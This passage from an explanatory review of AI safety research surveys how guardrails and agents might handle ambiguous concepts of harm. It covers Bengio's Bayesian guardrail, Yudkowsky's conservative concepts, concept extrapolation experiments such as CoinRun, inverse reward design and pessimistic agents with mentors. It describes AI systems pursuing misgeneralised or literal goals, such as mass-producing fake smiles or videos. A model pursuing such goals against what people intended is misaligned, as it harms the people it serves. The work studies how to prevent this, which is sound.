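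In their design, every statement that is either true or false names a variable. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is such a statement, while "Red is the best color" is not. Before training, a separate process rewrites most of the data as records of who said what. A newspaper column arguing that a waiter was harmed would become a record that its author made that claim on a certain date. The truth of the claim becomes another variable, which the system has to estimate. This separates how people use the word "harm" from whether harm occurred. A system trained to imitate text would tend to confuse the two. The paper describes what the rewriting process must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it.

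The design also requires *semantic coverage*, which means that the system must not confidently rule out the intended reading of a statement unless the data logically require it. Any remaining ambiguity then shows up as uncertainty in its answers. This property is crucial for a guardrail, which cannot flag harm under a reading that the system has ruled out. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues assume that a system with enough data and computing power will have it. They cite the language skills of existing models as support and suggest tests, such as checking whether answers stay the same when a question is paraphrased or translated.

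A contested claim such as "sharing the record harmed the patient" may or may not have a definite truth value. If it does, the system tries to estimate it, with no guarantee of reaching the moral truth. If it doesn't, the argument for the system's accuracy does not apply to the claim. So the design handles a vague instruction best when the people who wrote it had something definite in mind, and helps less when people simply disagree about what harm is.

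The guardrail now uses the system's overall estimate of the probability of harm, averaged over theories and readings, instead of looking for the most pessimistic plausible theory. It compares the log-odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the log-odds if it withholds the answer. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of harm to the probability of no harm. If releasing the answer raises the log-odds by a set amount or more, the guardrail withholds it.

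This rule can be far more cautious about an unlikely interpretation when the harm is otherwise rare than when it is common. Suppose an answer is certain to do harm under an interpretation with a weight of 0.001 and makes no difference to the chance of harm under any other. If the chance of harm without the answer is one in a million, releasing the answer multiplies the odds of harm by about 1,000 and raises the log-odds by 6.9. If the chance without the answer is one in ten, the log-odds rise by only 0.01. A worst-case rule that kept the interpretation in its plausible set would block the answer in both cases.

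Unlike the 2024 bounds, the paper's main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of harm beyond a set level even with the guardrail in place. The limit is the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training starts, in any group with similar training scores. The second is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. The paper argues that both are small because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors that training doesn't reward, but it acknowledges that neither number can be computed directly in practice. The theorem measures danger using the exact posterior, and the paper acknowledges that this leaves open whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards.

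People, not the system, choose which event counts as harmful. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call this a very difficult normative decision. They add that a definition able to withstand pressure from a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, though their own argument does not need a perfect definition. Designers can describe the event in ordinary language and let the system consider several readings of it, as in the 2024 proposal, but the reading with the highest harm probability is no longer guaranteed to determine the verdict.

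These ideas remain largely untested. The 2024 simulation used a toy problem small enough for exact calculation. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the new paper, describes the safety case as resting on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. The research LawZero lists includes an overview of Scientist AI and a study of whether language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity, but no trial of a guardrail that bounds harm across interpretations. More money is now available for such work. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (September 2026) reports that LawZero will spend part of the C$300 million on researchers and computing power.

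## Can a concept learned from a few examples be extended cautiously?

The Bayesian proposals would learn what "harm" means from the whole record of human culture. Two older proposals start with only a handful of cases that people have labelled, such as actions they approve of and actions they don't. Many rules fit the same labels but classify new cases differently. One proposal is to choose a rule that accepts as few new cases as possible. The other is to generate several rules that fit, then either ask people which one they meant or act in a way that does reasonably well under all of them.

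### Conservative concepts

The first proposal comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers on AI safety, and appears in Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on a reference website. Yudkowsky has a numerical concept in mind. He says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. At least four rules fit all seven answers:

| Rule | How many numbers it accepts | 7? | 9? | 21? |
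|---|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 | Yes | No | No |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | No | No | No |

A learning algorithm normally picks the simplest rule, "all odd numbers", which also accepts −1 and 9^999. Yudkowsky wants a rule that is simple but accepts as few cases as possible. The second and third rules qualify to some extent. The fourth is the narrowest, but it only repeats the examples, so it accepts nothing new. Yudkowsky gives no formula for how much simplicity to give up for a narrower rule.

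The need for narrowness is clearest when a system searches hard for the best way to satisfy its concept. An early alignment proposal was to train an AI on smiling faces as examples of outcomes to bring about. The simplest concept that separates smiling faces from other things might also include tiny molecular smiley faces, and the AI could make far more of those than of real smiles. A conservative concept might accept only the smiles of humans who are feeling pleasure. Yudkowsky thinks this comes closer to what people wanted, but he doesn't call it a solution, since an AI could still produce such smiles by giving people heroin.

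His main test case is the *burrito problem*, in which an AI is shown five burritos and five other things, then has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. The concept it learns has to be broad enough to allow a sixth burrito that isn't a molecular copy of the first five, but it also has to exclude a burrito that contains botulinum toxin, although none of the five rejected examples contained any. If a designer added a burrito with botulinum to the rejected examples, the AI might learn to avoid only botulinum and still use ricin. After a ricin example, it might still use radioactive iodine. A conservative concept keeps the AI close to the approved burritos, which contain no poison, so the designer doesn't need to think of every poison.

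For this to work, the concept has to apply to burritos rather than pictures of burritos. A poisoned burrito and a wholesome one can look identical on camera. Yudkowsky therefore wants the AI to apply the concept to the *causes* of what its sensors record, which requires a world model that represents what is inside the burrito.

A commenter on the article suggested that all this amounts to a simple classifier with a heavy penalty for false positives. The suggested quantity to minimise was

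100(1 − λ) × (false positive rate) + (1 − λ) × (false negative rate) + λ × (penalty for complexity),

where λ sets the importance of simplicity. The number example shows why the formula isn't enough if the error rates come from the labelled cases. "All odd numbers" makes no mistakes on the seven labels, so both error terms are zero however heavily the formula weights them. Only the complexity penalty is left, and it favours "all odd numbers". Yudkowsky's own reply was that the labels may be ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed, so the AI lacks the information to work out what people meant and has to stay very close to the approved cases.

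### Narrow for "safe", broad for "harmful"

If an AI may act only when an action fits its concept of "safe", it treats everything outside that concept as if it were harmful, so a narrow concept of "safe" is a broad concept of "harmful". The worst-case rule has the same effect, because it permits only the actions that every plausible interpretation accepts. If the first three number rules were rival concepts of "safe", the permitted numbers would be the primes from 3 to 19. Adding the fourth rule would leave only the original examples. Both approaches must exclude such rules, and they do so by preferring simplicity. Bengio's prior gives short theories more weight.

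Caution requires a narrow boundary around whichever concept permits an action. Drawing a narrow boundary around examples of *harm* would make the system less cautious. From ten poisonings with botulinum toxin, for example, it might learn a concept of harm that covers only botulinum.

A conservative concept also copies any harm already in the approved cases. If all five burritos contain an additive that slowly damages the liver, and nobody has noticed, the sixth burrito will probably contain it too. Under this proposal, people don't have to list the ways things can go wrong, but they still have to recognise a harmless case.

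No method can guarantee correct answers to every new question from a limited set of labels. Suppose two hospitals have approved and rejected exactly the same actions so far, but would disagree about whether an assistant may tell a patient's adult daughter about a diagnosis. An assistant that sees only the labels cannot know which hospital it works for, so if it must never do what its hospital would reject, it has to refuse or ask. The same limit applies when a computer learns to tell cats from dogs, because some strange rule always fits the training pictures equally well. Computers still learn this task well enough to be useful, since a classifier that is right about nearly all ordinary pictures can be wrong about a strange one without much harm, but a guardrail is needed most in the strange cases.

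### Conservative plans

Yudkowsky applies the same idea to the steps of a plan. A conservative planner makes a burrito by buying the ingredients and cooking them rather than by building nanomachines to assemble one. In another example, an AI watches people run around in a computer game and then has to get a box to the end of a room. It could fly, but under a conservative plan it stays on the ground because the players did.

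A conservative planner is meant to limit the damage when another safeguard fails. Suppose an AI's measure of its side effects has a loophole, and the plan with the best score turns all the matter within reach into pink cars. Some step in that plan, such as taking stars apart for materials, will look nothing like the steps people have approved before. A conservative planner would not take that step automatically, even though nobody had foreseen the pink cars.

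Sometimes an unusual step is better. For example, a nanomachine might make the burrito with fewer side effects than any kitchen. Yudkowsky suggests that the planner could then flag the step for the user to decide on. As is common with human checking, the user may not understand the nanomachine. Yudkowsky also warns that a powerful optimiser might find something dangerous that still counts as conservative.

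Flagging unusual steps requires no definition of harm, which appeals to anyone who doubts that a good one exists. But whether a step is unusual doesn't determine whether it is harmful. Conservative planning would flag a new vaccine because the first patients to receive it undergo something unusual. It would also let a hospital discuss diagnoses with patients' relatives if the hospital had always done so, even though this may harm the patients.

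### A probability distribution over "burrito"

In *To me, the most natural way* (March 2016), Paul Christiano disagreed that designers need to build narrowness in. He proposed that the AI keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" means and make the object most likely to be a burrito, rather than the most burrito-like object possible. An object with an extreme amount of some burrito-like quality might fail to be a burrito on several readings of the word, so its overall probability of being one would be low.

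Yudkowsky was not sure this would be cautious enough. Suppose the rejected examples include stale burritos and the approved ones are fresh. The object with the highest probability might then be far fresher than any real burrito. Having several hypotheses might prevent this if one of them is that a burrito can be too fresh, but he did not think this was obvious. He also worried that the AI might learn how people classify burritos and then produce a weird object whose appearance makes people certain it is a burrito.

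The disagreement depends on how the AI weighs different readings of a concept and how it combines their scores, as an example with invented numbers shows. On one reading, fresher is always better, while on the other, a burrito can be too fresh. An ordinary fresh burrito has a 0.95 chance of qualifying on either reading, while an extreme object has a 0.999 chance on the first and a 0.2 chance on the second. If the AI gives the second reading a weight of 0.05, the extreme object scores 0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.959 and beats the ordinary burrito. If the weight is 0.1, the extreme object scores 0.919 and loses. Choosing the object with the highest *minimum* score would favour the ordinary burrito at any weight, as long as the AI considers the second reading. Yudkowsky allowed that fitting many hypotheses well at once, which he distinguished from maximising their average, might amount to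 conservatism.

Three days later, in *It seems critical to distin...*, Christiano (2016) distinguished two cases, and the distinction matters for harm too. In one, designers hope the AI will extend "burrito" to new data as they intended, which Christiano felt hopeless about. In the other, "burrito" means whatever a particular judge would accept after enough time, and the judge is a process people can actually run. The AI then only has to avoid mistakes about the judge's verdict. If "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, an AI rewarded by the judge can learn it without any special mechanism for conservatism.

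Yudkowsky answered that extending the concept conservatively from samples seemed much easier than building such a judge, which might have to know about every poison that people could detect with enough computing power. Christiano hoped that the judge would need to be only modestly more capable than the AI that makes the burritos. If it examined 1% of them, it could spend 50 times as much computing on each one, and judging would still use only half as much computing as production. He acknowledged that simply asking the judge would not be enough, and said the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win. A laboratory can test burritos for many poisons, but it cannot test whether a breach of a patient's wishes counts as harm, which a judge of harm would need to settle.

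### Model splintering

The second proposal, *concept extrapolation*, comes from Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman of the company Aligned AI. They observe that most concepts refer to bundles of features that usually occur together. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death. People before the twentieth century could define death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart went along with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and restart it. A police AI that still used the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients.

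Armstrong and his colleagues use the term *model splintering* for a change in the world, or in a system's picture of it, after which the features bundled in a concept no longer occur together. Concept extrapolation means extending the concept to these new cases while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. In the case of death, most people settled on brain death as the definition. Franklin and colleagues add that technology for repairing brains would force another revision.

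Harm looks like a concept of this kind. When a driver runs over a healthy pedestrian, the pedestrian is badly off, worse off than before, and worse off than if the driver had braked. Each of the three accounts of harm picks out one of these features, and in an ordinary accident they agree. They differ in cases philosophers invent, such as the cannonball that would have killed Batman anyway, and in some ordinary medical cases. An AI that learned "harm" from traffic accidents would have no evidence about which of the three features people cared about.

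In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes splintering as a matter of degree. At one extreme, a car in a new colour is still obviously a car. At the other, a new theory of physics may replace the objects that a concept was about. Sometimes an old concept has one clear successor, and sometimes several. Temperature has at least two: the physicist's quantity, which relates energy to entropy, and the feeling of being hot or cold.

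Armstrong has also tried to describe splintering mathematically, treating a world model as a set of features and a probability distribution over their values. A model of a gas might contain pressure, volume and temperature, related by the ideal gas law, while a more detailed model contains bouncing atoms. A translation between the two sets of features lets one compare the distributions. If they match, the new model only refines the old one. If they match imperfectly, the old model contained errors, and concepts based on it may need revision. Armstrong told AXRP that he doesn't know whether the formalism is useful except as an aid to thinking, because it is general enough to describe both successful and failed extrapolation.

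He also thinks there may be no true essence of human values for an AI to find. His example of a successful extension without one is "all men are created equal", which was extended to votes for women although its writers did not intend that. He prefers to find out by experiment how often such extensions go well.

### Combining the candidates

In concept extrapolation, a system generates several candidate extensions of a concept that fit its training data, then chooses among them or combines them. Armstrong's standard example is an AI that learns its goal from videos of happy people. One reward function that fits the data, R1, scores how happy people are, and another, R2, scores how many videos of happy people exist. An AI that adopted R2 might fill the universe with videos.

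Armstrong thinks the first step is harder. He argues that once R1 is on the list, most of the problem is solved, because the system can ask people which reward they meant or act conservatively between the two. He describes asking as a practical stopgap for current systems, which are much less capable than people, but says it ultimately won't work as the way to resolve the ambiguity.

One conservative combination he suggests is to add the logarithms of the rewards, so that the system maximises

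R = log R1 + log R2.

The logarithm rises steeply near zero and flattens as the reward grows, so the system gains more by improving a low reward than a high one. As either reward approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the system will never let one reward fall to zero to increase the other.

Say that the AI spends a share x of its resources on making people happy and the rest on videos. Let R1 = x. Videos are cheap, so let R2 = 1000(1 − x). Then

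R = log x + log 1000 + log(1 − x).

The log 1000 is a constant, so it doesn't affect the choice. The sum is highest at x = 1/2, where its slope, 1/x − 1/(1 − x), is zero, so the AI spends half of its resources on people and half on videos.

Other cautious-sounding rules give very different results. If the AI maximises the smaller of the two rewards, it puts 99.9% of its resources into making people happy, because the smaller reward is highest when the two are equal, at x = 1000(1 − x), which gives x = 1000/1001. If it maximises the plain average, it puts its resources into videos instead, because each unit moved there adds as many as 1,000 points to one reward and takes only one from the other.

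| Rule | Share spent on people if R2 = 1000(1 − x) | Share spent on people if R2 = 1 − x |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the rewards | 0% | Any share is equally good |
| Sum of the logarithms | 50% | 50% |
| Smaller of the rewards | 99.9% | 50% |

The last column counts videos in thousands instead of one at a time. Only the units have changed, but two of the three rules now recommend something else. The smaller-reward rule did well in the first column only because the units happened to make videos look plentiful. If the units had made happiness look plentiful instead, the rule would have put nearly everything into videos.

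Changing a reward's units doesn't affect which choice maximises the sum of the logarithms, but changing where its scale starts can. If people would have some happiness without the AI's help, so that R1 = x + 0.5, the best share for people drops from 50% to 25%. The number of candidate rewards also matters. If the system lists "videos in colour" and "videos in any format" as separate rewards, and the same videos satisfy both, the sum contains log(1 − x) twice and people get only a third. Bengio's 2024 test had a similar weakness, because splitting a theory into variants made each one easier to ignore.

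Spending half of the universe's resources on videos nobody wanted is an odd result for a cautious method, though far better than spending all of them. The waste arises because the AI has to pursue something, and the candidate goals compete for the same resources. Guarding against harm is easier in this respect, since a guardrail can often satisfy every interpretation by rejecting the action. Using the sum of the logarithms as a guardrail would be a mistake, however. The sum prevents any reward from falling to zero but allows a large loss on one interpretation in return for a gain on another, which the worst-case rule would not.

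Armstrong himself called conservative combination "more a placeholder than a full method". It works poorly when the candidate goals are direct opposites. An AI can easily combine a goal that values human flourishing with one that values paperclips by producing some of each, but it can't easily combine human flourishing with a goal that values extreme suffering.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong, raised the possibility that someone wants a high bank balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and a low one afterwards. This candidate fits all the evidence so far. Armstrong replied that a real reversal should leave traces in what the person says and does. Without such traces, the system could treat the reversal like an arbitrary exception to a scientific law, since other human values don't behave that way and people would reject the reversal if asked. He also suggested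 that strange candidates might cancel one another out, because for each one that reverses a value there is another that doubles it. Filan objected that the average of a value and its opposite is zero, which would leave the system indifferent. Armstrong answered that the system needs a prior over candidates, as in science. The conservative combination therefore still relies on a judgement about which candidates to take seriously.

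### Experiments with ambiguous data

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers tested whether a program could generate several concepts from ambiguous examples. *What is Aligned AI / Stuart Armstrong working on?* says that Aligned AI's first version of the problem used pictures of lions, always in the desert, and huskies, always in snow. A program could learn to tell the animals apart or merely to tell sand from snow, and either distinction would fit the training pictures equally well. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman illustrate the same ambiguity with an apocryphal story about the Pentagon, in which a vision system learned from photographs of tanks in forests on sunny days and of empty forests on overcast days, so it could succeed by detecting the weather.

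Programs that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays were actually detecting the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. Such a program is least useful for untreated patients, who need it most.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes DivDis, a method that learns several classifiers at once. It needs labelled examples and unlabelled ones from a new setting, where features that went together in the labelled examples no longer do. In the paper's illustration, the labelled pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, and the unlabelled ones include cows in the desert.

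DivDis uses a single neural network with several outputs, or *heads*, each of which is a separate classifier. Training rewards every head for classifying the labelled pictures correctly. It also penalises each pair of heads for the *mutual information* between their answers on the unlabelled pictures, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because one head could always give the opposite of the other's answer while relying on the same feature. A further term stops a head from giving the same answer to every unlabelled picture. After training, people label a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, though a single picture of a cow in the desert might be enough, and the system keeps the head that gets the most right.

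In one test, Lee and colleagues used pictures of birds and removed every training example that showed a waterbird over land or a landbird over water. They measured accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background each method handled worst. DivDis reached 82.4%, against 34.8% for an *ensemble*, a set of independently trained classifiers whose predictions are combined. Using labels to pick the better member of such an ensemble raised the figure only to 36.0%, because nearly all the independent classifiers had learned to rely on the background. This supports Armstrong's view that getting the right candidate onto the list is the harder step. It also points to a risk for any guardrail that relies on several models for its interpretations, because models trained separately on the same data may all make the same mistake.

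DivDis also needed few human answers. With four labelled pictures from the new setting, it beat two other methods that used 128. On a large set of tumour images from a hospital absent from the labelled data, its accuracy was 90.4%, while the best rival method reached 86.7%. It did worse on photographs of celebrities, with a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%. A rival method reached 81.1% when the researchers tuned it with labels for each group, but only 40.6% without them.

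Aligned AI's *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* made the unlabelled data less helpful. Each picture shows a face with a word written across it. In the labelled set, smiling faces always carry the word "HAPPY" and the others "SAD". The unlabelled set includes some conflicting pictures, such as a smiling face with "SAD" on it, and the *mix rate* is their share of that set. The program has to produce one classifier for expressions and another for text. Two copies of a perfect text classifier would average 75%, because they would get all the text and half of the expressions right, so only scores above 75% suggest that the program has learned to tell the two concepts apart.

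DivDis works best at a mix rate of about 50%, where expression and text are statistically independent. Aligned AI reported that its method scored 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%. Low mix rates matter most for safety, because a system should need only a few odd cases, not thousands, to detect that the features it associates with a concept no longer occur together. The company says it is aiming for a method that needs only one such case.

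In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) moved from pictures to an agent that acts. CoinRun is a simple platform game with monsters and lava, where the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The researchers trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. In one test level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

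Their own agent used an algorithm called ACE. It explored 50 of the new levels without receiving rewards, compared them with its training data, and produced two candidate rewards that matched "go right" and "get the coin". A *prudent* version maximised the average of the two. Another version showed a person one picture for each candidate and used their single answer to identify the correct one.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
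|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent agent, average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| Agent with one human answer | 71.70% |

About half of the improvement over the standard agent came without any human answer, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a system to act cautiously when nobody is available to ask. Averaging worked here partly because an agent can often collect the coin on its way to the right, and because each reward was worth one point. The happy-humans example shows what averaging does when neither condition holds. Even the best agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Armstrong and colleagues did not include an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels, so it is unclear how many of those failures came from the agent's goal and how many from lack of skill at the game. The ACE algorithm is proprietary, and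 the paper does not explain how it produces its candidates, so other researchers cannot repeat the test from the paper alone.

The concepts in all of these experiments are easier to work with than harm, because the designers built in two concepts, knew what they were, and chose ones a person could tell apart by looking at a picture. Armstrong points out that even a picture of two identical digits, one above the other, contains hundreds of usable features, such as each curve of each digit. Unlabelled data narrow these down by showing which features can appear without the others. But no picture shows whether a patient would have been better off without a drug, so unlabelled scenes alone would not be enough to distinguish the counterfactual account of harm from the temporal one.

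### Capabilities and goals

In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised a more general difficulty for plans of this kind. He argued that an AI's capabilities may begin to generalise far more easily than its goals. The AI would act effectively in situations very unlike its training, but the goals it had learned in training would no longer match what people wanted. If that happened quickly, a method that had worked on weaker systems might fail on the stronger ones it was needed for.

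Armstrong accepts this description of the danger and, in the AXRP interview, presents concept extrapolation as a response. He says that an AI becomes more capable largely by improving its model of the world. In his view, the result will be terrible if the AI's goals stay the same while the model changes, but the goals can keep up if each change in the model also triggers an extension of them. His reply explains what a solution would have to do, but it doesn't show that the extension would be correct or that a capable AI would adopt the extended goals as its own.

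Filan also worried that a superintelligent system might need adjustments that nobody could learn from sorting photographs. Armstrong answered that the experiments are meant to help build a theory, and that he doesn't expect to scale up an image classifier. He would trust the method with a powerful system only if the theory were solid enough. The published experiments have not yet produced such a theory.

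The 2026 design by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues requires semantic coverage, which amounts to Armstrong's first step because it keeps the intended reading among the candidates. Some researchers now pursue the second half of the problem under the name *value generalisation*, but this is so far a research plan and not a tested method.

An image classifier from 2022 had to discover from scratch that "happy" might refer to a face or to a word, whereas a large language model can list several meanings of "harm" when asked. It is less clear that the model will notice, in the middle of a task, when an action is harmful in one sense but not in another, and this now looks like the hardest part. For example, an instruction telling a hospital assistant to "update the emergency contact" doesn't mention privacy, even if the update includes the patient's whole record.

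## How do planning agents act, and ask, when several rewards or constraints fit the evidence?

An assistant that notices two readings of "update the emergency contact" must choose whether to send the phone number, send the whole record, send nothing, or ask. Planning researchers studied such choices long before language models could carry out tasks, mostly with simulated robots on small grids. Each robot has a reward function or a set of *constraints*, which limit what it may do, and the evidence fits several candidates. These candidates correspond to the interpretations of harm in a guardrail's plausible set.

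### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt, so she writes a reward for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then meets lava, which Alice never considered. If it takes her reward literally, it may drive straight through the lava.

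They solve this by treating the reward Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. She had only lava-free maps in mind when she wrote it. On those maps, a reward that punished lava would have led to the same driving, so the robot should consider both rewards equally likely to be what she meant.

To make this precise, they describe a route by a list of numbers, such as how many cells of each terrain it crosses. Multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results gives the route's reward. They assume that Alice is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good routes on the training map, as judged by her true weights:

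P(written reward | true weights w) ∝ exp(s × w·f),

where f contains the average terrain counts of the routes that the written reward produces on the training map, and s measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over the true weights. Since the training map has no lava, the lava entry in f is zero, and the lava weight drops out of the formula. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot ends up exactly as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

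The robot still has to pick a route. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it loses one point per step, and that the direct route takes four steps and crosses one lava cell, while a detour takes eight steps and avoids lava. The robot thinks lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. On average, the direct route scores −4 and the detour −8, so a robot that averages drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging over rewards is the same as planning with one average reward, which wastes the work of computing the uncertainty. They instead sample reward weights from the posterior and choose the route that does best under the worst of them. With lava at −10, the direct route scores −14 and the detour −8, so the robot takes the detour.

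A robot's choice of route can depend on whether it looks for the worst weights once per route or once per step. For example, a route might cross two unfamiliar terrains that one sampled set of weights values at −10 and +10, and the only other set values at +10 and −10. Both sets give the whole route a total of zero, so it looks harmless if the robot picks the worst set once. Picking the worst set at each step gives −20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the step-by-step version much more robust, probably because the other version works only if a single sampled reward is bad for every dangerous terrain. A follow-up paper, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), lists both versions as options.

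Worst-case planning also depends on where a feature's scale has its zero. Suppose one action involves three units of a feature, another involves one unit, and each unit is worth either −1 or +2. The worst cases are −3 and −1, so the robot picks the second action. If we subtract three from every measurement without changing the actions themselves, they have 0 and −2 units. The worst cases are then 0 and −4, so the robot picks the first action.

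The robot therefore has to compare each reward with a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several, including the robot's starting state and the average features of routes on the training map. The training average worked best, which they attribute to the training and test maps being similar. They expect the best choice to vary by case. The formal definitions of harm had the same problem with choosing a default.

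The lava test measured how often a robot entered lava cells. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the easiest version, the robot had a separate sensor reading for lava. In another, two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed on lava, with one reading it as the target and the other as grass. The hardest version gave the robot no label for lava, only fifty raw numbers for each cell. The cautious robot entered lava substantially less often than the literal one, and using the raw numbers directly made little difference to that result. Both robots entered lava more often when the reward relied on a classifier that sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for the target.

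Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, even a giant pot of gold. The method also works only if one of the robot's candidate rewards reasonably approximates the true reward. If the robot recorded terrain as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of those values would match what Alice wanted, and guarding against the wrong candidates would not protect her.

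### Mixtures of safe behaviour

People can also show an agent what is acceptable. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) considers drivers with different destinations and styles who all obey the same rules. The agent is told that all the driving it saw was safe, but not what the rules are or what each driver was trying to achieve.

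Their method describes a way of driving by its *feature values*, the expected totals of things such as speed or closeness to other cars, with later moments counting for less. It assumes that each rule is a linear constraint, which puts a limit on a weighted sum of the features. Suppose one driver has the values (0.2, 0.6) and another has (0.6, 0.2). An unknown rule has the form ax + by ≤ c, and both drivers obey it:

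0.2a + 0.6b ≤ c
0.6a + 0.2b ≤ c

Adding the two lines and halving gives 0.4a + 0.4b ≤ c, so the midpoint, (0.4, 0.4), obeys the rule whatever a, b and c are. The same holds for any other mixture of the two drivers. It doesn't hold for (0.6, 0.6), because the rule might be x + y ≤ 0.8. Both drivers are exactly at that limit, and (0.6, 0.6) exceeds it.

We also can't assume that (0.2, 0.2) is safe, because a rule can set a minimum as well as a maximum. If the features measured signalling and distance from the car in front, for example, a driver with less of both might be dangerous.

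The agent may choose any behaviour whose feature values are a mixture of the demonstrated ones, and no other. This is a worst-case rule, because the agent treats every linear constraint that all the demonstrations satisfy as plausible and obeys them all. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set of behaviours is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions. For any behaviour outside the mixtures, some combination of rules and goals forbids it while making all the demonstrators' driving perfect.

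An agent can mix two drivers' behavior by tossing a coin at the start of a trip and copying one of them. This is different from averaging their steering, which would take the agent into an obstacle that one driver passes on the left and the other on the right. The guarantee covers expected totals over many journeys, so it limits how often something bad happens on average but not what happens on a particular trip.

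Inferring a reward from the demonstrations and adding it to the new task can fail even with perfect information. Suppose a rule allows drivers to take a shortcut past a school on at most half of their trips, and a driver in a hurry takes it exactly half the time. A reward without a constraint can explain this only if the shortcut and the long way are equally good. Taking the shortcut every time would then be just as good, but it would break the rule. Lindner and colleagues prove that in some cases every reward an agent could infer has this defect.

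The researchers tested their method on ten-by-ten grids with 20 goals and 10 cells with limits on how often the agent could visit them. Across 100 random runs in each of three settings, the method consistently produced safe behaviour, while none of the methods that inferred a reward did. An agent that copied the best demonstration was safe until the researchers changed how movement worked.

The second test was a simulated crossroads, where the agent learned from cars turning left and right and then had to drive straight on. With about 200 demonstrations, it did this well. The reward-based method usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances. With few demonstrations, the planning program sometimes found no permitted way to drive, and the car stood still before the junction, which was safe in the simulation but earned no reward.

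The method depends on safe demonstrations and on features that capture everything important. If one demonstrator drove recklessly, any behavior between that driver's and the others' would be permissible. If no feature records whether a car frightens cyclists, the agent may frighten them more than any demonstrator did.

### A pessimistic agent and its mentor

Both methods described so far start from features that somebody has chosen. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent to avoid disasters that nobody had described. The agent is a mathematical ideal, not a working program. It considers an unlimited list of world models that predict both its observations and its rewards.

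The agent ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps adding models from the top until their combined probability exceeds β. Then it follows the plan with the highest expected reward under the worst model it has kept. The number β sets how pessimistic the agent is.

Suppose an agent has three models with posteriors of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The usual procedure earns 0.5 under all three. An untried shortcut earns 0.9 under the first, 0.8 under the second and nothing under the third. If β is 0.95, the first two models are enough because their posteriors sum to 0.98. The shortcut's worst case is then 0.8, so the agent takes it. If β is 0.99, the third model must be included, the shortcut's worst case falls to 0, and the agent keeps to the usual procedure.

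A very pessimistic agent would hardly ever try anything, so Cohen and Hutter give it a *mentor*, a person or a trusted program that can choose actions on its behalf. The agent regularly estimates how well the mentor would do, using a world model and a model of the mentor drawn at random from its beliefs. The mentor takes over for that step if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case estimate by more than a randomly chosen margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the chance of its asking for help falls towards zero. They give no bound on how long this takes, and know of none for an agent in an unrestricted environment.

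Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has not happened yet, provided a program within certain limits on time and memory could detect it. As β approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time. Either the mentor's own action brings E about or E never happens. The probability is at least

1 − (1 − β)/q,

where q is the prior of a particular false world model, a twin of the true one.

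The twin agrees with the true model until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Before E happens, no observation can favour the true model over its twin. The true model's posterior is unlikely to fall far, for the same reason as in the 2024 bound by Bengio and colleagues, so the twin's posterior is unlikely to fall far either. If β is close enough to 1, the twin stays among the models the agent considers. Any plan that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or turns to the mentor.

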